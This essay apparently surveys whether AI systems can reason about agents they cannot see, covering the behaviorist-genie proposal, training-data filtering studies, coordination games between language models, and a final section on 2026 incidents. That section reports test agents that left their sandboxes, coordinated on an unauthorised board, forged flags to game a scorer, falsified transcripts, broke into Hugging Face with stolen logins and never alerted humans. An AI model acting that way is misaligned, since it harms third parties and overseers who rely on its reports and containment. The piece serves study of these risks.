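This story has a weakness, because the AI would have to think about hostile aliens to suspect them of installing the block, and a working block would prevent that. However, an AI could notice a gap in its thinking without knowing what was missing, like the family doctor who expects specialists to know of diseases she hasn't heard of, and it could investigate for that reason alone. Instead of a block, the essay recommends making the AI resistant to manipulation by distant minds, but its author admits to having no idea how.

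### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky's broader version is the "behaviorist genie", which understands material objects and technology extremely well but is allowed to model minds only with an approved class of limited models. The name refers to the era of psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, when scientists avoided discussing what went on inside people's heads. Such an AI might know that people leave a building when an alarm sounds without working out what any of them is thinking.

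Arbital suggests that this one restriction could reduce several dangers together:

- The AI would be less likely to create a suffering mind by modelling a person in too much detail.
- It would find it harder to deceive or manipulate its programmers, because it couldn't predict them well.
- It would find it harder to improve its own intelligence if the restriction also covered its own mind.
- It wouldn't model hostile superintelligences elsewhere.

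The AI might still invent technology that changed the world. But it couldn't help its makers with cognitive science or understand what they really wanted, which rules out several obvious ways of teaching it their values, even for limited tasks. They would also still have to solve most of the other problems of building a safe genie.

Arbital describes two broad designs. In one, an AI that can modify itself detects when an ordinary problem is turning into a problem about minds, then handles it with the approved models. This requires a test that never classifies a person as a harmless calculation but still allows enough calculations for the AI to be useful. The AI also has to notice when it is modelling people indirectly, for example when predicting traffic requires predicting drivers.

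In the other design, the AI uses known algorithms, doesn't improve itself, and may model only the subjects on a list that people have approved. They could leave distant superintelligences and the manipulation of programmers off the list. This might be most of what is needed, but only if the AI never found a way around the list. Approving subjects could also take a lot of work. An example on Arbital has an AI that tries to open a new area of human modelling every second. If each request took a minute to check, 60 people would have to be checking at all times.

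Either design would protect best against plans that need a detailed model of another mind, such as extortion without a message. A behaviorist genie could still believe that rivals probably exist, which is enough to motivate a first strike. Its simple models might even make a strike more likely, because it would have to reason shallowly about other agents. In Kuusela and Roy's simulation, reasoning about a peaceful neighbour's motives prevented attacks that shallow reasoning allowed.

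### Christiano's objections

Christiano's doubts about the danger of a hostile mind inside the AI were partly about priorities. He thought developing AI slowly enough for this danger to matter would fail for other reasons, so there was no need to guard against it. He also thought people would have to build an AI that judged its own weaknesses accurately anyway, and that such an AI would know whether it could safely think about aliens.

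Yudkowsky still thought a smaller mind could defeat a powerful AI whose goals held it back. But he largely accepted Christiano's warning about credibility and said he wouldn't raise this danger early with people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously.

Christiano's strongest point is about an AI judging its own weaknesses, but it works less well against the behaviorist genie. The genie's makers would deliberately limit how well it could model itself, so it might be unable to make that judgment. The makers would need to know in advance which subjects were dangerous for it.

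Christiano was also sceptical of the behaviorist genie. In a comment on Arbital, he said the idea might become relevant one day but wasn't worth thinking about until people had run out of urgent problems. He would be shocked if developers accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that people could control only until it started thinking about them. He thought such an AI would have a deeper fault that would probably cause trouble in some other way.

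The two also disagreed about whether an AI can follow instructions without understanding the person who gives them. Christiano favoured AI systems that predict what people would tell them to do, because asking a human about every important decision would soon become impractical. He doubted that an AI could obey an order to do no harm unless it could predict what its user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that a genie could make a burrito without predicting what people would think of the long-term social effects of AI burrito-making. It could try to avoid unnecessary side effects and tell people about any large ones it expected, so they could check them first.

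Christiano expected most of his system's errors about people to be harmless. The main new catastrophic risk he saw was that the system might think it was in a simulation. So he acknowledged that even the kind of AI he preferred carried a risk close to the one the ban was meant to address.

### Whether a model can work out what nobody told it

No study appears to have tested a ban on thinking about distant agents. The nearest evidence comes from language models whose developers withheld other kinds of information. That evidence shows how well models stay ignorant of what was withheld, but not how an AI would behave if it had never considered aliens or hidden rivals.

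In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could infer a fact that no single piece of their training data contained. They gave five large cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked for a renamed city's real name, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city's country and its food, although the questions included no distances. It had combined thousands of measurements during training and connected the result with what it already knew.

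The models also described simple mathematical functions after seeing only example inputs and outputs, and they learned something about a coin's bias from individual tosses. But they struggled with more complex functions, and their results varied a lot with the training run and how the question was asked. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the far more complicated inferences that would matter for safety. The researchers also used datasets designed to contain the answer, whereas ordinary training data contains a lot of irrelevant material.

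That judgement applied to models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that tested both, so more capable models may well do better again. Later studies found related abilities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models that had learned to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models could use facts from earlier training data to draw conclusions about later data.

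Inferring that aliens might exist seems easier than identifying Paris from a list of distances. A model trained on the facts that life arose on Earth and that there are billions of other planets would need only a short step to infer that life might have arisen elsewhere. Working out what a particular superintelligence would threaten is much harder. Removing every mention of aliens from the training data would therefore probably do little to prevent the general belief that they might exist, but it might delay the detailed reasoning that blackmail requires.

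### How long filtered knowledge stays out

Filtering means removing documents about a subject before a model trains on them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged training documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total. In another version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

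The filtered models did much worse than an ordinary model on questions about dangerous biology, and about as well on other subjects. Filtering was also harder to undo than attempts to suppress the knowledge after training. Attackers can usually undo such suppression with a few hundred steps of further training, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. Further training on unrelated text didn't undo the effect of filtering either.

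O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much protection in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who could run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect finding good training material to be harder for an attacker. The benchmark and documents the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to produce.

The protection failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of another model and gave the filtered models a passage containing each answer. The models answered well, because they lacked particular facts but not the ability to use them. A technique called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, made the models worse at using the passage. But no combination of defences worked when the models were both trained further and given the passage.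 Similarly, if an AI can search the web, one article about distant superintelligences might be enough to teach it about them.

They also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. This didn't work better than filtering alone, and it often increased the models' scores on the dangerous questions. They suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. If so, telling an AI false stories about other agents could make it better at thinking about them.

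More recent methods may make ignorance last longer. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also trained models against predicting such text well while they learned everything else. A model with a billion parameters could still catch up with an unfiltered model, but it needed more than 20 times as much medical text to do so as it did after filtering alone.

Finding everything to remove is also difficult. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a filter that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. As an alternative, it discusses confining unwanted knowledge to particular parts of a model and then deleting those parts, which can work even if developers identify only half of the harmful examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise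 harmless documents, so it may be better to remove only those passages. Other minds would be especially hard to filter out, because almost everything people write involves them.

### Filtering what a model reads about AI

Filtering training data may be better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies such as writing abuse or trying to help with harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites studies in which reducing models' exposure to harmful material made it harder to get them to refuse requests about it. An AI that had never learned about threats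 might likewise be worse at refusing them.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested how training on text about AI systems affects a model's behavior. They trained four models, again with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. The models then chose between two actions in imagined situations. In one situation, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

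| What the model read about AI | Bad choices on questions matched to the added documents | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI improved the model's choices, but adding good examples improved them far more. Many of those examples described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it, so the model learned about the harmful option as well as the better one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge, because the examples also showed the model what to do. But it shows that a model can know about harmful options and still choose them less often than a model trained on very little text about them.

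The difference remained after the usual further training for helpfulness and safety. When Tice and colleagues also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with ordinary data made the bad choice 34% of the time, and the one trained with good examples 9%. Surprisingly, the model trained with extra stories of bad conduct now did better than the one trained with ordinary data. This may be because later training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already recognises.

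Random guessing would produce bad choices 50% of the time, so a rate of 45% is weak evidence that ordinary data makes a model prefer them. Tice and colleagues used small models and short questions, and they couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance. The models never had to carry out a plan. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that saying nothing about a danger is the best way to prepare an AI for it.

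Tice and colleagues still think filtering is useful in some cases. One is filtering out detailed information about how people monitor a model's written reasoning, because that information could help the model work out when someone is watching. An unseen overseer is closer than a fact about biology to the agents Yudkowsky had in mind, but Tice and colleagues didn't test this kind of filtering separately.

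### What an unaware AI cannot protect

The AI also can't take care of anyone it never thinks about. For the strongly concerned AI in the earlier survey example, looking for inhabitants first was worth 4.4 more than taking the region immediately, and an unaware AI with the same values would miss that gain.

Suppose that thinking about other minds also gave the AI a 1% chance of falling under the control of a hostile superintelligence. The strongly concerned AI would be better off unaware only if it would lose more than 440 by being controlled, which is over four times the 100 it would lose by destroying the inhabitants. An AI that cared nothing for inhabitants would gain nothing here by thinking about them, so any risk of coercion would be a reason to avoid doing so. A ban on thinking about other minds therefore sacrifices the least benefit when the AI would not have used the knowledge kindly.

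A behaviorist genie would have a similar problem with people nearby. It could learn that crushing people kills them, and avoid doing so. But if it had to dig a tunnel through a cemetery, then with its simple models it might not understand why anyone would object.

Yudkowsky's suggestion that a genie should avoid unnecessary side effects could help, because an AI that leaves things alone by default may spare inhabitants it has never imagined. It helps less when the task uses up the place where they live. If the genie described its plan before starting, its operators could then consider the inhabitants on its behalf. They might know about the cemetery, or think to ask whether an icy moon has life under its surface. But a probe in a galaxy 100 million light years away can't wait for their answer, so its makers would have to let it think about inhabitants or decide before launch what to do about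 them.

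## Experiments with language models that cannot see their counterpart

An AI that can't contact another agent can still try to predict it, and researchers can test how well today's language models do this. In a typical experiment, each model knows about the other player but can't hear from it. The models answer in separate sessions, and the researchers compare the answers afterwards.

### Focal points and the agreement rate

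The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. Two friends who must meet in Paris without arranging a place might both go to the Eiffel Tower. The tower is a focal point, because each friend expects the other to think of it. Similarly, most people say heads when they and a partner win a prize only if both name the same side of a coin.

Without names or other cues to set the options apart, players can only guess. A player who chooses at random among *n* options is guaranteed a 1/*n* chance of matching the other player, and no strategy guarantees more. If the players win by giving different answers, the guaranteed chance is (*n* − 1)/*n*. For the 26 letters of the alphabet, the chances are about 4% and 96%, so differing should be much easier than matching. But two copies of a program that always gives the same answer to the same question will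 always match, even when they need to differ to win.

To estimate how often two copies of a model would give the same answer, researchers run it many times. If *m* of its *N* runs give a particular answer, that answer contributes

(*m*/*N*) × ((*m* − 1)/(*N* − 1))

to the agreement rate, and the total covers every answer the model gave. A model that says "Paris" in 40 of 50 runs and "New York" in the other 10 has an agreement rate of about 67%.

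### Sixteen models and 301 people

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models 12 open questions, such as to name a city, a flower, a disease or a positive number. Each question had three versions. In one, any valid answer would do. In another, models were promised a reward for giving the same answer as another language model, and in the third, for giving a different one. Each model answered every version 50 times, with no memory shared between runs, which produced 28,800 answers. The study also had 301 human subjects, who each answered all 12 questions in one version and could earn a $1 bonus.

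| Task | People | Copies of the same model | Pairs of different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Both people and models responded to the rewards. The models were much more alike than the people to begin with, which helped them match but made it harder for them to differ.

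The models changed their usual answers when they had to match another player. They chose the number 1 5.8% of the time when any positive number would do, but 78.8% of the time when they had to match. Their most common choice of city changed from Tokyo to Paris. They seem to have looked for an answer that would stand out to the other player. When they had to differ, they often looked for an obscure answer and chose the same one. Kyoto and Ulaanbaatar each made up about 17% of the cities they named.

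The averages hide large differences between models. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61% of the time when any answer would do, 85% when they had to match and 12% when they had to differ. Gemma 3 27B stayed at 92% or 93% in all three tasks, so the rewards barely affected it. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with its copies less often when it was trying to match (79%) than when it wasn't (89%).

The models could have differed more often. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. The models therefore knew plenty of other answers but didn't spread their choices widely enough without this instruction. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, increased agreement in all three tasks, so a user who lowers it to help copies match also makes it harder for them to differ.

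### Telling a model who the other player is

In the main experiment, the prompt described the other player only as another language model. Ballestero and colleagues then repeated the two rewarded tasks with different descriptions. One prompt described the other player as a person, and another as a person using an identical copy of the model.

| What the prompt said about the other player | Change in agreement when matching | Change in agreement when differing |
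|---|---|---|
| A person using an identical copy | +1.7 points | −2.0 points |
| A person | +0.9 points | +1.2 points |

None of these changes was statistically significant. Yet the models had processed the information, because when their written reasoning mentioned the other player's identity at all, it usually described the player as the prompt did. When they had to choose differently from a copy, they wrote roughly a third more than before and discussed choosing at random more often.

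The experiment can't rule out a modest effect. Given the margins of error, mentioning a copy could have changed average agreement by as much as 5 points when models tried to match and 7 points when they tried to differ. The one clear exception was models that don't reason before answering, which became significantly better at differing when they learned that they faced a copy. They had been the weakest at this task, so the information may have led them to a strategy that the reasoning models were already using.

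In the matching task, the other player's identity may have mattered little because the obvious answer works with almost anyone. Asked to name the same flower as the other player, 84% of people chose the rose, as did 94% of the models' answers. To choose it, a model needs to believe only that another player, whoever it is, is answering and finds the same flower obvious.

Learning that there was another player to match had a larger effect, raising agreement between copies from 58% to 72%. Some of that increase may have a different cause, because only the prompts involving another player included an instruction to think thoroughly. But that instruction can't explain why agreement was 72% when models were asked to match and 27% when they were asked to differ, since both prompts included it.

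### Playing against one's own name

A model has more reason to care who the other player is if that player can take advantage of it. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested this with a public goods game. In each of 20 rounds, two players receive 10 points each and decide how many to put into a common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the players share it equally. If a player contributes *C* points and the two together contribute *T*, the player's gain for the round is

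(10 − *C*) + 1.6*T*/2.

If both players contribute everything, each gets 16. If neither contributes, each gets 10. If one contributes everything and the other contributes nothing, the contributor gets 8 and the other gets 18.

Each point a player contributes gives 0.8 points to each of the two players. In a single round, a causal reasoner therefore contributes nothing, because it would lose 0.2 points for every point it contributed. An evidential reasoner contributes if doing so makes it more than 25 percentage points more likely that the other player contributes.

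In some games, Long and Teplica told each model that its opponent was "another AI agent". In others, they gave the model's own name, so GPT-4o would read that it was playing GPT-4o. This was untrue in the first two studies, where GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. Long and Teplica also told each model to favour the common good, told it to favour its own score, or gave neither instruction. They ran 100 games for each combination.

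The table gives the average change in a model's contribution per round when the prompt named the model itself as the opponent. It covers games in which both players had the same instructions.

| Model | Common good, first study | Common good, reworded | Own score, first study | Own score, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.3 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
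| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.1 | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −2.8 | −0.1 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first study, models instructed to favour the common good contributed less when told they were playing a copy of themselves, while those instructed to favour themselves contributed more. The largest change was 4.2 points, when a selfish Qwen3 played a Llama model instructed to favour the common good. When neither player had such instructions, calling the other player a copy changed contributions by about half a point or less.

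Every model except Llama had gaps of 2 to 3 points in the first round, before the players had seen each other's choices. The name itself therefore affected the models. Long and Teplica suggest that models trying to serve the common good may have been wary of betrayal. Neither causal nor evidential decision theory obviously predicts an effect that reverses with the instructions.

For the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models of their opponent every round, and no longer asked them to explain their reasoning. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's earlier responses had commented on the reminders, and one included a complaint about receiving a seventh reminder in the same game. After the changes, the largest average effect in any combination was 1.3 points. Because they made all three changes at once, it isn't clear which mattered most.

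In a third study, four real copies of the same model played together. When instructed to favour the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 now contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if the prompt named it as its own opponent, and Llama up to 1.5 points more. Both had contributed less in the first study. The name made no significant difference for GPT-4o. A name can therefore affect a model's behaviour, but the results don't support a general rule that models favour their own copies.

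Long and Teplica's models rarely mentioned that they were playing themselves, even when this changed their contributions. But in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, information about the other player changed the models' reasoning and hardly changed their answers. A model's written reasoning may therefore not reliably show whether its behavior depends on an agent it can't see.

### Similar players and other peers

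*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) came closer to testing the theory of correlated decisions. Nine models played a prisoner's dilemma after reading a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was to them. The score's effect varied greatly between models. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly to full cooperation as the score rose, while Gemini and Grok changed over several levels of similarity.

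Changing the payoffs altered the models' choices much as the experimenters' theory predicted, especially when the models reasoned for longer. This is some evidence of strategic thinking. But Gemini, Grok and a Qwen model also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed and was unavailable. A missing score gives no information about how similar the players are, so these models may have treated the mention of similarity as a cue to cooperate.

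Other experiments in 2026 measured how models respond to different kinds of counterpart:

- In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when their partners kept changing. Most models showed no such drop.
- In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 62.9% of AI agents cheated when another agent was present but silent. The figure was 66.2% after a message from a dishonest peer and 55.7% after one from an honest peer.
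- *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes another team's finding that a model's rate of self-preservation rose to nearly 100% when a peer was present. This is a second-hand account, so it deserves less weight.

The average cheating rates are again misleading because the models behaved so differently. DeepSeek agents cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent peer, 98.3% after the dishonest message and 45% after the honest one. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did, whatever the message. Every agent in this comparison had a peer, so the differences show the effect of what the peer said, not of knowing that the peer existed.

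### Whether more reasoning helps

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found no clear sign that models coordinate better without contact when they reason for longer, as they should if such coordination depended on working out what the other player would think. They gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the models had to pick the same option, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured central options while people used a wider range of cues. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to humans raised their agreement to the human level or above.

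Aharon and colleagues also varied how long two models reasoned before they answered. More reasoning didn't improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often produced an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. The researchers had shuffled the options between runs, so choosing the first one couldn't reliably lead two players to the same answer.

A similar pattern appeared in a bargaining game. A person and a model each decide, without contact, which of them should get each disk on a board. If they agree, the chosen player scores the disk's value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. People scored an average of 18.8 alongside the smaller model and 32.0 alongside the larger one, while the models scored about 28.5 in both cases. Raising the amount of reasoning from low to high made almost no difference to either side.

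Reasoning may help models more when they must choose differently from another player than when they must choose the same option. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, reasoning models did better than other models at differing and about equally well at matching. The two groups of models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than that of Aharon and colleagues, who varied the amount of reasoning within the same model.

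### How a belief about the opponent takes hold

Reasoning can also lead a model to the wrong view of its opponent. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied this in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. A model with 14 billion parameters played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each against programs with fixed strategies. One program always cooperated, one always defected, and one chose at random. A "tit-for-tat" program copied the model's previous move, and a "grim" program cooperated until the model first defected, then defected for the rest of the game.

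The model could see up to ten earlier rounds but had to infer the opponent's strategy. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence and measured which strategy it would name and which move it would make. This table compares its answers before and after its full reasoning.

| Opponent | Correct strategy named, before | Correct strategy named, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
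|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

The model generally formed a belief about the opponent before it committed to a move. Its belief typically stopped changing 29% of the way through the reasoning against the program that always defected, and 88% of the way through against tit-for-tat. The choice of move usually remained open until about 98%.

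A correct belief about the opponent wasn't always necessary for choosing the best act. The model seldom recognised the random player, but defecting was the best response anyway. Under the formal test, mistakes about an opponent are harmless when they don't change which act is best.

Against tit-for-tat, however, reasoning made the model play worse. In 95% of the rounds where it ended with the wrong strategy, it had considered the right one and abandoned it. As both sides defected more, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a program that always defected. It then defected again, and the opponent's defection in response seemed to confirm the mistake. This resembles the Hobbesian trap, although here the fear was only on the model's side. In one round, terms related to exploitation appeared in its internal processing about 600 tokens before it wrote anything about being exploited.

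The study used one fairly small model and opponents that never learned. The model could also see its opponent's earlier moves. An AI reasoning about an agent in another galaxy would have no record of that agent's actions, so it could not use them to correct its mistakes.

### Shared training and shared strategy

Language models may agree just because they learned the same habits from much of the same text, so agreement between copies does not prove that they are thinking about each other. Copies agreed 58% of the time in a task that gave them no reason to. Pairs of models that gave similar answers in that task also agreed more often when they had to match, and even when they had to differ and agreeing counted against them.

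Runs can also agree often without the correlation that evidential cooperation requires. Suppose a model answers "rose" in 90% of runs. Two runs will agree at least 81% of the time, but if someone already knows the model's 90% rate, seeing one run's answer doesn't help them predict the next. Even after a run that answers "tulip", the next run is still 90% likely to answer "rose".

A model that can't predict its own choices could treat its answer as evidence about its copies. ECL relies on this inference. Ballestero and colleagues measured how often answers matched, not whether the models treated their own choices as evidence. The experiment with similarity scores comes closer to testing this, but its models may have responded to the suggestion of similarity without reasoning from it.

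Most of these experiments also used older models. Ballestero and colleagues collected answers in November 2025 from models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Newer models may make more use of information about an unseen player. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models in a text game where characters move objects between containers while others are out of the room. The model must decide whether to tell a teammate what a container holds, ask the teammate, or do nothing.

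Models released before mid-2025 did no better than chance when they couldn't write out their reasoning. The best recent models were about as good as ten human players at tracking what other characters knew. But they still failed to recognise when they lacked information themselves, unless they could reason in writing. This weakness matters for ECL, which requires an agent to learn about others by examining its own thinking.

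The stakes in all these games were low. A model that names the wrong flower or contributes too few points loses nothing it could use later, so its behaviour may not show what it would do if resources or its own survival were at risk. The models in the coordination games also knew that another player existed, so these games don't show how a model behaves when it has never considered one. The players couldn't try to set up a way to communicate with each other, whereas some AI agents tried to do so during tests in 2026.

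## The 2026 incidents: agents that reached other systems during tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found ways to contact each other and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Neither company intended its agents to reach anyone outside the test, but the agents in the two cases had very different beliefs about the organisations they harmed.

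### How separate agents found one another

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent tries to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed environment without direct internet access, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store, where they could see traces of one another's activity.

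Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

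The agents' original instructions were ordinary ExploitGym tasks. One agent remarked in its reasoning that its task included no instruction for the agents to help each other. The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible. It had also noticed other agents using the store, guessed that some might have similar tasks, and left a request for help where they might see it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

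Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI reports in its technical account that no model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to join.

Even earlier, on 12 May, during training, an agent couldn't get a file it needed. It reasoned that an agent in some other environment might have the file, so it left a note asking for it. This required only a class-level belief, because the agent didn't know of any particular helper. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own.

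OpenAI thinks this habit grew out of training in which models used an official tool to work together. Training then sometimes also rewarded agents for using improvised channels. OpenAI erased the old messages when it rebuilt the store on 6 July. But the model behind most of the later attack had trained while the earlier board existed, and erasing the messages did not remove what it had learned about looking for other agents. Its agents were communicating again within two days.

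### What the agents did for one another

Unlike the models in the coordination experiments, the agents no longer had to guess what the others would do once they were in contact. They shared discoveries, divided up work and asked permission before risky steps. An agent with little time left passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Several agents invented the same conventions independently, and they often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was because many of the agents were copies of the same model working on similar problems.

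The agents' similarity didn't prevent every misunderstanding. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing their messages so that others could verify the sender. At least 19 had done so by 13 July, though one of them apparently trusted a signature without checking it.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information. Many would stop running before they could see the result. One that still had a large budget hesitated, but then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents rarely made explicit trades.

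These sacrifices are good evidence that agents will help copies of themselves to their own detriment, but not that they do so because they treat their own choices as evidence about what the copies will choose. The behaviour looks a little like evidential cooperation, because the helpers expected nothing back. But the agents could talk to one another, the organisers of the experiments sometimes put heavy pressure on volunteers, and OpenAI had trained the main model to work in groups.

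### An attack to learn about a scorer that did not exist

The agents worked out within a few hours how to produce correct flags without completing their tasks. They didn't simply submit those flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought that an automated scorer would read a record of their work and reject any flag obtained by cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks with the flags they already had.

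The agents spent days trying to find out how the imagined scorer worked and how to deceive it. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that contained another AI's attempts at a similar test, and asked whether anyone had login details. Another agent found some the next day. After an agent gained access to private data on 11 July, hundreds of others switched to working on the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

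The two accounts of the incident differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI emphasises that agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that most mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The table shows how many had each reason, and an agent could have several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
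|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or earlier attempts. An AI system produced these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully. The two motives also overlap, since records of earlier attempts might show how the scorer worked, so the accounts differ more in emphasis than in substance.

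If the scorer was the main motive, much of the attack depended on an unobserved agent that didn't exist. An agent certain that nobody would check its work would have had little reason to keep investigating the check. Similarly, in pre-emption, an AI could attack a rival that wasn't real.

The agents also falsified records because they feared the scorer, which didn't exist. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked entries, though the ones investigators found were small tests. When the agents reasoned about altering transcripts, their aim was always to deceive the scorer. They hardly ever discussed hiding anything from the people who would eventually read the transcripts.

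### What they thought about Hugging Face

The agents knew Hugging Face by name, knew that it was real and deliberately broke into it. The later investigation found that agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. It found none that concluded the attack was allowed, although the investigators searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. These findings contradict an early article by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the agents might not have thought of the attack as cheating.

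This knowledge rarely stopped them. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third objected when another agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for data, and the email was never sent. A more typical agent admitted it was exceeding its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

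The agents also used accounts belonging to people who had nothing to do with ExploitGym. The agents needed to know nothing about these people except that their login details worked. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system was responsible for the attack but didn't yet know which model was behind it. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

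### Isolation as an assumption

OpenAI had assumed that the test environment was isolated, and it had several chances to discover that this was false. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how the company missed earlier signs of agents escaping their test environments. One team noticed the message board in May. In late June, staff investigating an alert traced it to agents using the store to communicate, but decided that they didn't need to stop the test. The store then crashed on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't realise how important the communication was.

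Agents can also help other agents without ever running at the same time as them. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents didn't need to know that the later ones would exist. A plan to keep AI systems apart therefore has to cover what they leave behind as well as the messages they send each other.

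Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents based on that model had taken part in the attack, and they noticed that it sometimes adopted the agents' point of view. The investigators don't know why a large share of the agents suddenly stopped on 12 July, and nobody can say how the attack would have ended if they hadn't.

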